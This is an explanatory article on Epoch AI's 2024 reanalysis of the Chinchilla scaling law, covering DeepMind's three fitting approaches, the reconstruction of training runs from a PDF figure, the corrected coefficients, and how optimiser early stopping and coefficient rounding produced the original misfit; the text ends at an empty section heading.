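# Epoch AI's 2024 replication of the Chinchilla scaling law

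## What did the Chinchilla paper estimate, and how?

The Chinchilla scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a large language model's quality to its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and used it to design a model called Chinchilla. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text, and they estimated the answer in three ways. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication from the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the third estimate came from a faulty fit.

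A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The loss, L, measures the model's error in predicting the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

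Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. When the model reads text, it performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their count was within about 10 per cent of 6ND.

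Once C is fixed, a developer who doubles the model's size must halve the amount of training text. The compute-optimal split is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Large training runs are too expensive to repeat, so researchers can't find this split by trial and error at full scale. Instead, they train models across a few orders of magnitude in size and data, fit a curve called a scaling law to the losses, and extrapolate (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, *(Mis)Fitting*, 2025).

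### The question in 2022

In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that the earlier experiments by Kaplan's team understated what a model could learn from less text. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it along a planned schedule. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all their models, but the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann's team instead matched the schedule to the length of each run. Their tests supported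 this choice, since a schedule more than 25 per cent too long clearly hurt the result.

Hoffmann et al. trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. No run used all the available text, so they could treat the training loss as a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text.

### Three approaches

In Approach 1, the team trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, training each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed each run's curve of loss against compute, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and noted its model size N and amount of training data D. They fitted two power laws to these values, N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, where C is compute. Since N times D must equal C/6, a and b should add up to 1. If a is 0.5, model size and data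 should both grow with the square root of compute.

Approach 2 fixes the compute instead. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, using as many tokens for each model as the budget allowed. At each budget, the final losses plotted against model size form a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points to estimate the exponent a. The valleys are not exact parabolas. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, simulated noise-free data from the published Chinchilla formula and found that this mismatch shifts the estimated optimum by 0.3 to 4.1 per cent, depending on how widely the model sizes are spread.

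Approach 3 fits one formula for L in terms of N and D to the final losses of all these runs, then derives the optimal split from it algebraically.

Each approach gives a recommendation for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in Approach 2. The intervals in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of bootstrap estimates, which the team produced by refitting each law 100 times on random samples of 80 per cent of the data.

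| | Exponent a | Interval for a | Best model size for Gopher's budget | Tokens needed for a 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 67 billion | 21.2 trillion |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 63 billion | 26.5 trillion |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 40 billion | 94.1 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues called the predictions "comparable", and for their main purpose they were. All three exponents are far below the 0.73 of Kaplan's team, and all three approaches imply that Gopher was several times too large. But Approach 3 already disagreed with Approaches 1 and 2 in the paper's own tables. Its interval for a lies entirely below both of theirs, and its printed estimate of 0.46 falls just outside its own interval. At Gopher's compute budget, Approach 3 implies training a 40-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens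 per parameter, while Approaches 1 and 2 imply a little over 20. The gap widens with scale. For a 400-million-parameter model, the three approaches give 8.0, 7.7 and 9.2 billion tokens, but for a trillion-parameter model, Approach 3 gives about four times as many tokens as the others.

### The formula and the optimal split

The formula in Approach 3 is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with five constants to estimate: E, A, B, α and β. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would make this much error. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, which can only approximate the perfect predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. These two penalties together make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β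 set how quickly each penalty shrinks: with α = 0.34, doubling the model cuts the parameter penalty by about a fifth.

Hoffmann and colleagues motivated the form by splitting a model's expected error into these same three parts. Theory suggested exponents of around one half. The fit gave lower ones:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

To find the best split for a budget C, substitute D = C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and set its derivative to zero. After multiplying through by N, the condition is

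αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and trains it on 1 per cent fewer tokens, the compute stays the same. The parameter penalty falls by 1 per cent of αA/N^α, and the data penalty rises by 1 per cent of βB/D^β. These amounts are equal at the optimum, because otherwise making the model larger or smaller at the same compute would lower the loss.

Putting D = C/(6N) back into this condition and solving for N gives

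N_opt = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β)

Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the optimal number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = G^(−2) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The irreducible loss E drops out, so it does not affect how compute is split between parameters and tokens. A and B affect only the constant G. Whether the optimal number of tokens per parameter changes with compute depends only on α and β. If they are equal, a is one half and the ratio is the same at every budget. If α is larger than β, as in the original fit, the ratio rises with compute. With the printed exponents, it rises by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, which is why Approach 3 diverges from the other approaches at large scale.

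### How the team fitted the formula

The team searched for the values of the five constants that brought the formula closest to the observed losses. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, so that an error of a given percentage counts the same at high and low losses, and measured each discrepancy with the Huber loss. For a discrepancy r and a threshold δ, the Huber loss is r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ and δ × (|r| − δ/2) when |r| is larger. A run far from the curve therefore affects the fit less than it would under ordinary least squares. The team set δ to 0.001, so the linear part begins when the formula is off by about 0.1 per cent. They reported that larger thresholds made the formula fit the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly, while smaller thresholds made no difference.

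The team minimised the sum of these Huber losses over all runs using L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that moves downhill step by step, guided by the slope and a running estimate of the curvature, until it meets a stopping rule. Such a method can settle in a minimum that is not the lowest one, so it is usually started from many places. The team used a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the approach as widely used and sets out the same procedure, in which L-BFGS is run from every grid point and the result with the lowest fitting loss is kept.

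Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 predicted smaller optimal models and attributed this to the fitting method. The formula fitted low-compute runs worse, so the Huber loss treated many of them as outliers and the larger runs dominated the fit. The team had also seen signs that the optimal model size grows more slowly at high compute than a straight power law implies. A fit dominated by the larger runs would reflect that slowdown and predict smaller optimal models. This explanation was reasonable at the time, but it assumed that the optimiser had found the best-fitting constants.

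### Why others reused Approach 3

Approaches 1 and 2 estimate only the best model size for a given compute budget, while Approach 3 predicts the loss for any pair of N and D. A company that expects heavy use of its model may prefer a small one that is cheap to run, trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. It can use the Approach 3 formula to estimate how much higher the loss would be than that of a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

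*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) calls Approach 3 "the quintessential loss model for LLMs". Most of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed fit a law that predicts performance directly, and many of them adopt or adapt either the Approach 3 formula or the older one from Kaplan's team. Czech and colleagues list more than ten extensions that add or change terms in the Approach 3 formula to cover, for example, repeated data, lower numerical precision or pruned models. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the fitted values have also been used, in theoretical work on why scaling laws exist and in studies of how to divide compute between training a model and running it.

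Approach 2, though, is arguably more widely used than Approach 3 for analysing new experiments. Czech and colleagues find it in work from Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others. Approach 3 mattered because it gave a formula and five published numbers that anyone could use without training a model.

### Chinchilla

For Gopher's compute budget, the three approaches gave an optimal model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end, citing the size of their dataset and computational efficiency, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is the source of what *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) calls the "20-to-1" heuristic.

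Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same training compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1 per cent to Gopher's 54.4. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different mix of training text, but those differences are unlikely to explain margins this large.

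The result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but much weaker evidence about where the optimum lies. The printed formula correctly predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99). But by the same formula, Chinchilla was also too large, because αA/N^α is about 0.028 and βB/D^β is about 0.046, and the two should be equal at the optimum. DeepMind did not train a 40-billion-parameter model on the same budget, so Chinchilla's success could not show which of the three approaches was right.

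## What did Epoch AI do, and what did it find?

Checking Approach 3 requires the model size, number of training tokens and final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues published these only as coloured dots in a scatter plot, Figure 4 of their paper. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI turned the dots back into numbers and refitted the formula. They trained no new models, so the replication tests DeepMind's analysis of its runs, not whether new runs would give the same losses.

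### Reading the runs off a figure

The plot shows compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis, and loss as the colour of each dot. DeepMind's team had saved it as vector graphics, so the PDF stores every dot's coordinates and fill colour rather than a grid of pixels. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF to SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and used a short program to extract each dot's position and colour.

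Epoch AI's researchers used the axis labels as reference points to convert each dot's position into compute (C) and model size (N), then calculated the number of tokens (D) from D = C/(6N). To find the loss, they recorded the colour at each height of the colour bar next to the plot, which covers losses from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale. They could then look up the loss for each dot's colour.

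This gave them 245 runs. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the runs, reports that they range from 57 million to 16.2 billion parameters and from 245 million to 318 billion tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues named two sources of error. The size axis has no tick marks, so they assumed that the vertical centre of each label marks its value. The colour bar has only 256 colours, which limits the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01, or 0.015 at the high end. Errors from the colours fall on both sides of the true loss, so they should add more noise than bias to the fit. An error in the size axis would be more serious because it would affect every run systematically.

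The reconstruction is also incomplete, since Hoffmann and colleagues reported over 400 models and Epoch AI recovered 245 from the figure. The shortest of these runs used far fewer tokens than the 2022 paper's stated minimum of 5 billion, so the plotted runs do not quite match the paper's description.

### The refit

Besiroglu and colleagues removed five runs, then followed the published procedure, with the same Huber threshold and grid of starting points. Near 10^19 FLOP, some of the larger models had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute. The five removed runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, less than 0.4. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why these runs had such high losses.

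The table compares the original fit with the refits, with standard errors in brackets. The original coefficients have a third decimal here because Epoch AI took more precise values from the TeX file used to typeset the 2022 paper. It did this for the second version of its own paper, in May 2024.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit (240 runs) | Refit with the outliers (245 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) | 463.3 (145.0) |
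| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.512 (0.018) | 0.57 |

In the corrected fit, the irreducible loss E rises from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent β from 0.285 to 0.366, each a change of about four standard errors. A, B and α do not differ significantly from the original values. B is five times larger, but the runs determine it very poorly. A larger B raises the data penalty and a larger β lowers it, so the two can grow together with little effect on the predicted losses.

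The corrected formula therefore has a higher minimum loss, and the part of the loss caused by limited data falls faster as data increases. Over the range of the actual runs, these changes largely offset each other.

The five outliers affect the fit more than Epoch AI's appendix suggests. With them included, the test described below still rejects the original fit, and Besiroglu and colleagues reported an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, close to the usual 20. But the coefficients in the last column give 25.6 only at budgets near 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and they give about 6 at Gopher's budget. The appendix also lists a as 0.512, which is the value for 240 runs, although the α and β it reports give 0.57. Videau and colleagues, who do not mention removing any outliers, got an E of 1.91 and a B of about 13,000, close to the refit on all 245 runs.

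The original fit is rejected whether or not the five runs are dropped, but the close agreement with Chinchilla appears only when they are. There is a decent case for dropping them. A model with 0.4 tokens per parameter is far from any sensible optimum, and Videau and colleagues found on two other sets of training runs that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors where model size and data are most out of balance. A few such runs can distort the fit in the region that developers care about.

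### How badly the original formula fits

A residual is the difference between a run's actual loss and the loss the formula predicts. For the corrected formula, the residuals cluster tightly around zero. For the original formula as printed, Besiroglu and colleagues found an average residual of −0.05, so its predictions are too high on average. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, for example, the printed formula predicts a loss of 2.69 and the corrected one predicts 2.63. Imprecise colours cannot explain a gap of this size, since they add an error of at most 0.015. The corrected formula also had the lower Huber loss on 90 per cent of the runs.

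Most of this visible misfit came from rounding in the printed coefficients. The original formula also gives 2.63 for the example above once the third decimal is restored. The remaining disagreement is small for a typical run, and establishing it requires a statistical test on all the runs.

The test works as follows. Suppose that the original coefficients were the best fit to DeepMind's full data, and that the reconstructed runs are a random subset of that data. Then a refit on the subset should differ from the original only by sampling error. To find out how large that error is, Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula. They did this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gave them a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coefficient varies and how the coefficients vary together. If μ is the list of original coefficients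 and ν the list of corrected ones (with A, B and E as logarithms), the quantity

(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν)

measures the distance between the two fits in units of sampling error. Under the assumption being tested, it should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, one for each coefficient.

The first version of the paper, which used the rounded coefficients, gave a p-value below 10^−60 for the 240 runs. The second version gives 6 × 10^−50 for all 245. The exact exponents are unreliable because they depend on the normal approximation holding extremely far into the tail, but sampling error is still not a credible explanation for the difference.

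The joint result is much stronger than the results for single coefficients, where the first version gave p-values of about 10^−6 for E and 4 × 10^−5 for β. This is because the coefficients vary together, and a given β is plausible only with certain values of B and E. A fit can therefore be far from every plausible combination even though most of its coefficients look acceptable individually.

The test assumes that DeepMind's team plotted its data correctly. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that the team might not have, in which case the refit would describe the plot rather than the experiments.

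### Intervals that are too narrow

The second finding concerns the published confidence intervals, which look suspicious even without the reconstructed data. The 80 per cent interval for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, is only 0.001 wide.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018 for a. Assuming a normal distribution, an 80 per cent confidence interval extends 1.28 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so its width is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046, or 46 times the published width of 0.001. They rounded the standard error up to 0.02 and reported a factor of 50.

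Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower takes 50² = 2,500 times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that is 240 × 2,500 = 600,000. Without rounding 46 up to 50, the factor is 46² = 2,116 and the total is about 508,000. The paper gives 240 × 2,116 = 600,000, which mixes the two calculations. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both totals are more than a thousand times the number of runs DeepMind's team had.

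The published endpoints are rounded to three decimals, so the real interval could have been almost 0.002 wide, but even that width would require more than 100,000 runs. DeepMind's use of 80 per cent samples in its bootstrap doesn't explain the discrepancy either. If the team drew each sample without repeats, the samples would overlap heavily and the spread of estimates would be about half the true standard error, which would explain only a factor of 2 in a 46-fold discrepancy.

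In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues considered one innocent explanation, that DeepMind's team had fitted the losses recorded during each run as well as the final ones. This would have given the team hundreds of thousands of data points. But the team wrote in 2022 that it used final losses, and losses from the middle of a run would break its rule of matching the learning-rate schedule to the run's length.

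### Seventy tokens per parameter or twenty

Third, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original Approach 3 coefficients imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. The figure depends on the compute budget and on rounding, which is why it differs from the 60 in the 2022 paper's projection for Gopher.

The corrected fit removes the conflict with Chinchilla. At Gopher's compute budget, it gives about 18 tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla, αA/N^α and βB/D^β are now equal, at 0.028, which meets the condition for an optimal split. They were not equal under the printed coefficients.

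Because α and β are nearly equal in Epoch's fit, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters hardly depends on compute. It falls by about 6 per cent for every tenfold increase in the budget, whereas under the published formula it rises by a quarter. The 80 per cent interval for *a*, roughly 0.49 to 0.54, overlaps with the intervals from Approaches 1 and 2.

Besiroglu and colleagues reasonably took this agreement as support for their fit, but it is not independent confirmation, because Approach 3 uses the final losses of the same experiments as the other two approaches. The agreement does show that DeepMind's runs never supported a ratio of 60 or 70 tokens per parameter.

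### Is the reconstruction accurate?

Besiroglu and colleagues released the reconstructed runs and their code. Within weeks, the software-engineering blog Shape of Code (2024) published a second extraction, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*. Its author read the drawing instructions straight from the decompressed PDF, without converting to SVG first. His values for compute agreed with Epoch AI's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10 per cent.

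The disagreement came from the size axis, which has no tick marks. The blogger had used two reference points, the top edge of the plot at 100 billion parameters and a dashed line labelled 40 billion. He wrote to Besiroglu and Erdil, and Besiroglu replied that the line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, judging by Gopher's published compute budget. The model sizes in the neighbouring panel of the figure confirmed that the line is at 39.554 billion. Because the axis is logarithmic and both reference points are near the top, this small error grows to about 10 per cent for the smallest models.

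Shape of Code nevertheless argued that Epoch AI's label positions were inconsistent with a logarithmic scale, and refitted the formula with adjusted positions. It again placed the dashed line at exactly 40 billion. Epoch AI's positions for 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters are evenly spaced, and they put the line at 39.55 billion, the same value as in the exchange. The original size axis therefore appears to be right.

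The blog's refit is still a useful test of how much such an error would matter. It gave A = 370 (standard error 148), B = 2,399 (1,152), E = 1.80 (0.03), α = 0.33 (0.02) and β = 0.37 (0.02). All five are within about one standard error of Epoch AI's values.

Czech and colleagues used the same general method to extract data points from a figure in Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. They applied Approach 2 to the data and got an exponent of 0.5368 for training tokens, where Meta had reported 0.537. This supports the method's accuracy in reading the positions of points, but doesn't test its accuracy in reading losses from colours, because Meta's figure shows loss on an axis.

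The 2022 paper itself also has a problem with its parameter counts. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the counts it lists for 50 models with those implied by each model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. The standard formula gave a different count from the listed one for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, matched the listed count for 44 of the 50. N could therefore mean the listed count, the standard formula's count or the modified formula's count.

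Schaeffer and colleagues then ran Epoch AI's fitting code with each set of counts. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. In all three cases, the ratio fell slightly as compute increased. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by 0.6 tokens per parameter with the standard formula and by 1.2 with the listed counts.

They also deliberately changed the parameter counts to see what kind of error would alter the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changed A and left the trend in the optimal ratio flat. Adding a constant to every count had a larger effect, because it changes the counts of small models by a much larger percentage than those of big ones. Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest model, gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out the parameters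 that represent the vocabulary could cause this kind of error.

Stretching the size axis also changed the trend, and α changed in inverse proportion to the stretch. The two versions of the axis in the Shape of Code dispute differ by a stretch of only about 1.2 per cent, which by this rule would change α by about 0.004, a fifth of its standard error.

### Later work with the same runs

By 2026, researchers were using the reconstructed runs as an ordinary public dataset. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, dropped the same five outliers and got almost exactly the corrected fit, with E = 1.817, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. Because they used Epoch AI's data, their result confirms the fitting but doesn't show that the data was extracted accurately.

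Epoch AI also found that the Chinchilla formula does not describe the runs especially well. They held back a fifth of the data, fitted the formula and two methods that assume no fixed formula, a neural network and kernel regression, to the rest, and predicted the held-back losses. The two other methods had little more than half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula. The corrected coefficients are the best available for this formula, but another formula might fit the runs better.

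It is unclear how much that matters for the optimum. The neural network gave an exponent a of 0.48, close to the formula's 0.51. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) split the penalty for model size into separate terms for width and depth, and fixed all the exponents on theoretical grounds. Leaving out the ten runs with the fewest tokens, they found an optimum of 36 tokens per parameter. When they let the exponents vary, the one for data was 0.34, between the original 0.285 and the corrected 0.366. Videau and colleagues tried a formula in which the effects of size and data interact. It did clearly better than the Chinchilla formula on two other sets of runs, but about equally well on this one.

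Li and colleagues used the reconstructed data to study how the choice of starting points affects a fit, though they warned that the data might contain errors. Of the five schemes they tried, running L-BFGS from all 4,500 points on the grid gave the lowest fitting loss. When they started it only from the original published coefficients, it ended almost exactly at those coefficients, even though others fit the same runs better.

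## What had gone wrong, and how did the DeepMind authors respond?

Besiroglu and colleagues released the first version of their paper in mid-April 2024 without knowing why the original fit was wrong. Epoch AI said it had asked the DeepMind authors for help but got no response.

Soon after the replication was published, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's four equal contributors, wrote on Twitter that the optimiser had stopped before it reached the best-fitting coefficients. In May, Besiroglu and colleagues published a second version of their paper, which cites Borgeaud's thread and reports the DeepMind authors' view that early stopping caused the poor fit, the narrow intervals and the conflict with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. But early stopping does not fully explain the poor fit, because the same version traces most of it to rounding in the printed coefficients.

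Epoch AI also reported that the DeepMind authors planned to update their results and release the data, but they seem to have done neither. In June 2026, the preprint record for Hoffmann and colleagues' paper still listed a single version, from 29 March 2022. There was also still no explanation on the web page where Besiroglu and colleagues had announced their findings, so readers could not have learned from either page what had gone wrong.

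In 2026, researchers were still using data read off DeepMind's figures. Czech and colleagues did so in March, and *Ambiguous Fits* did so in October. Spencer Frei, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote *Ambiguous Fits* with Bruno Mlodozeniec, who did the research as a student there. They would have had good reason to use data from the original runs if the company had released it.

### How averaging stopped the optimiser

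The formula in the 2022 paper sums the Huber losses of all the runs. According to Epoch AI's account of the explanation, DeepMind's code averaged them instead. Averaging does not change which coefficients fit best, because dividing a function by a constant does not move its lowest point. But with over 400 runs, it makes the function and its slope more than 400 times smaller. The team then used L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS that can keep coefficients within set bounds, and left its stopping tolerances at their default values.

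The documentation page for the usual Python implementation, SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')*, gives two default stopping rules. The optimiser stops when the largest component of the slope is at most 10^−5. It also stops when a step that takes the objective from f_k to f_(k+1) satisfies

(f_k − f_(k+1)) / max(|f_k|, |f_(k+1)|, 1) ≤ 2.2 × 10^−9

The stopping rule is relative when the objective is above 1, so averaging has no effect on it. When the objective is below 1, the denominator is always 1, and the optimiser stops at the first step that lowers the objective by less than 2.2 × 10^−9, however small the objective already is.

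The Chinchilla objective is far below 1. With δ = 0.001, a run whose loss the formula mispredicts by 0.5 per cent contributes 0.001 × (0.005 − 0.0005) = 4.5 × 10^−6. If 400 runs each had that error, summing their contributions would give an objective of 0.0018, and the optimiser would continue until a step improved it by less than one part in 800,000. Averaging them would give 4.5 × 10^−6, and the optimiser would stop once a step improved the objective by less than one part in 2,000.

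Averaging also makes the slope rule easier to meet. Each run's Huber loss has a slope of at most 0.001 with respect to the logarithm of the predicted loss. Changing log A affects only the parameter penalty, which is about 14 per cent of the predicted loss for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. If every run were like that one and the formula missed them all in the same direction, the average slope along log A would be at most 0.00014, only 14 times the stopping threshold. In practice, some predictions are too high and others too low, so their slopes partly cancel and the average can fall below the threshold well before the fit is finished.

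Stopping early causes the largest errors in the directions where the objective is flattest. B and β trade off against each other, so the best fits lie along a long, shallow valley. The optimiser reaches the valley quickly, then moves along it in steps that barely lower the objective. DeepMind's search stopped well short of the corrected fit.

The original coefficients may show where the search began. A and B are almost equal, at 406.4 and 410.7, and both have natural logarithms of about 6.0. The starting grid included points where both logarithms were 5. An optimiser that started at one of those points and stopped early could well have left A and B close together, though their similarity may be a coincidence.

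Epoch AI's researchers said they could reproduce the original fit by repeating the mistake on the reconstructed runs, averaging the losses and using default tolerances. This is good evidence for Borgeaud's explanation. It also supports the reconstruction, because where an optimiser stops depends on the data as well as the starting points, so substantially different data would probably have produced a different fit.

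### Why the intervals were so narrow

The same fault explains the implausibly narrow confidence intervals. To simplify, suppose there is only one coefficient, x, and the summed objective near its lowest point is (k/2)(x − m)², where m is the best value of x and k is the curvature. The slope is k(x − m), so an optimiser with a slope threshold of g stops once x is within g/k of m. Averaging over n runs replaces k with k/n, so the optimiser stops within ng/k of m, a distance n times as large. If the starting point is already that close, x never moves, and the optimiser returns the starting point whatever the exact value of m.

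A bootstrap works only if the estimate follows the minimum of the loss from one resample to the next. If the optimiser keeps stopping at about the same place, the estimates hardly differ, even if the minimum moves. The published interval for the exponent a therefore reflected how consistently the optimiser stopped there, much more than how well the data determined a.

This account also fits the fact that the original estimate of a lies outside its own interval. Bootstrap estimates should normally scatter around the value from the full data, but these lay to one side of it.

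Besiroglu and colleagues ran the optimiser to convergence on every resample. In the first version of their paper, they used BFGS, an algorithm similar to L-BFGS that stores a full estimate of the curvature. They reported that it got very close to the minimum without a grid of starting points.

### The rounding error

The TeX source of the 2022 paper has β = 0.2849, which the paper rounds to 0.28. The rounding is correct, but 0.0049 is nearly the largest error that rounding to two decimals can introduce, and β is the exponent on D, the number of training tokens, which is in the billions. For 10 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.12, so rounding β raises the data penalty by 12 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.65. Rounding α and E offsets a little of this, and the predicted loss ends up about 0.06 too high.

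Epoch AI had a similar problem. In the first version of its paper, the main equation has A = 514.0 and B = 2,115.2, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The table has A = 482.0 and B = 2,085.4, and the web page gives those values with exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the equation implies an optimum of about 14 tokens per parameter, while the web page's more precise values imply about 18. In the second version, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that even exponents with several significant figures may not be precise enough, because N and D are so large.

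### What each error changed

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the three sets of coefficients by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable the observed losses are under each set. They treated the probability of an error as proportional to exp(−Huber loss), with an added scale parameter for how widely the errors spread, which they fitted separately for each set. A higher value means a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the data are about 2.7 times as probable.

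The table adds the optimal split that each set implies for Chinchilla's compute budget, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP.

| | Original fit, rounded | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Optimal tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |
| Optimal model size | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Optimal training tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

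Rounding explains most of the poor fit, accounting for 276 of the 318 points of log-likelihood between the printed coefficients and the corrected ones. Early stopping accounts for the other 42. Under the likelihood ratio test that Epoch AI used, with five degrees of freedom, even a 42-point gap would arise by chance with a probability of only about 10^−16.

Early stopping explains most of the error in the allocation. It made the estimated optimal number of tokens per parameter 3.2 times too high, and rounding multiplied it by a further 1.6.

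Rounding β raises nearly all the predictions together, so they plainly conflict with the observed losses. The coefficients from the unfinished search have errors that offset each other over the range of DeepMind's runs, so they predict those runs almost as well as the corrected coefficients do. Chinchilla's compute budget lies far beyond that range, where the errors no longer cancel.

DeepMind's team evidently used the unrounded coefficients for its own calculations, because these give the same 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget as the 2022 paper. Only people who used the formula as printed would have got the much higher ratio in the first column.

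This division between the two errors assumes that the reconstructed runs represent DeepMind's full data. The corrected fit uses only 240 runs, so part of the gap between 59 and 18 could come from the choice of runs. Epoch AI recovered the original coefficients from the reconstructed data, which suggests that this part is small.

Besiroglu and colleagues do not say which compute budget their figure of about 70 tokens per parameter applies to. The unrounded coefficients give 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the printed ones give it at about 3 × 10^22. Neither set gives 70 at the budget used for Chinchilla. The unrounded coefficients give 59 at that budget, which is the fairest figure to compare with Chinchilla's 20.

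### Was it a replication?

Some readers objected to the subtitle of Epoch AI's paper, "A replication attempt". In a 2024 online discussion, one reader wrote that the phrase had led them to expect a failed attempt to repeat the Chinchilla experiments, which would have been major news. Epoch AI had instead reanalysed data from a figure and found somewhat different coefficients. The reader considered this a valuable contribution, but thought that the title oversold it, that the tone was needlessly confrontational, and that "reanalyzed" would have been a better word.

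One of the Epoch AI researchers replied that one of the three approaches had failed to replicate because of a software bug, and that he did not see how else they could have put it.

The complaint about the title is fair. A reader who saw only the title could easily conclude that the advice to train smaller models on more text had failed, when the correction made Approach 3 agree with that advice. The complaint applies less to the paper itself, because the second sentence of the abstract says that the replication covers only Approach 3 and uses data reconstructed from plots. The reply is also accurate, but it uses "replicate" in a narrower sense than many machine-learning researchers would assume.

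### The same hazard elsewhere

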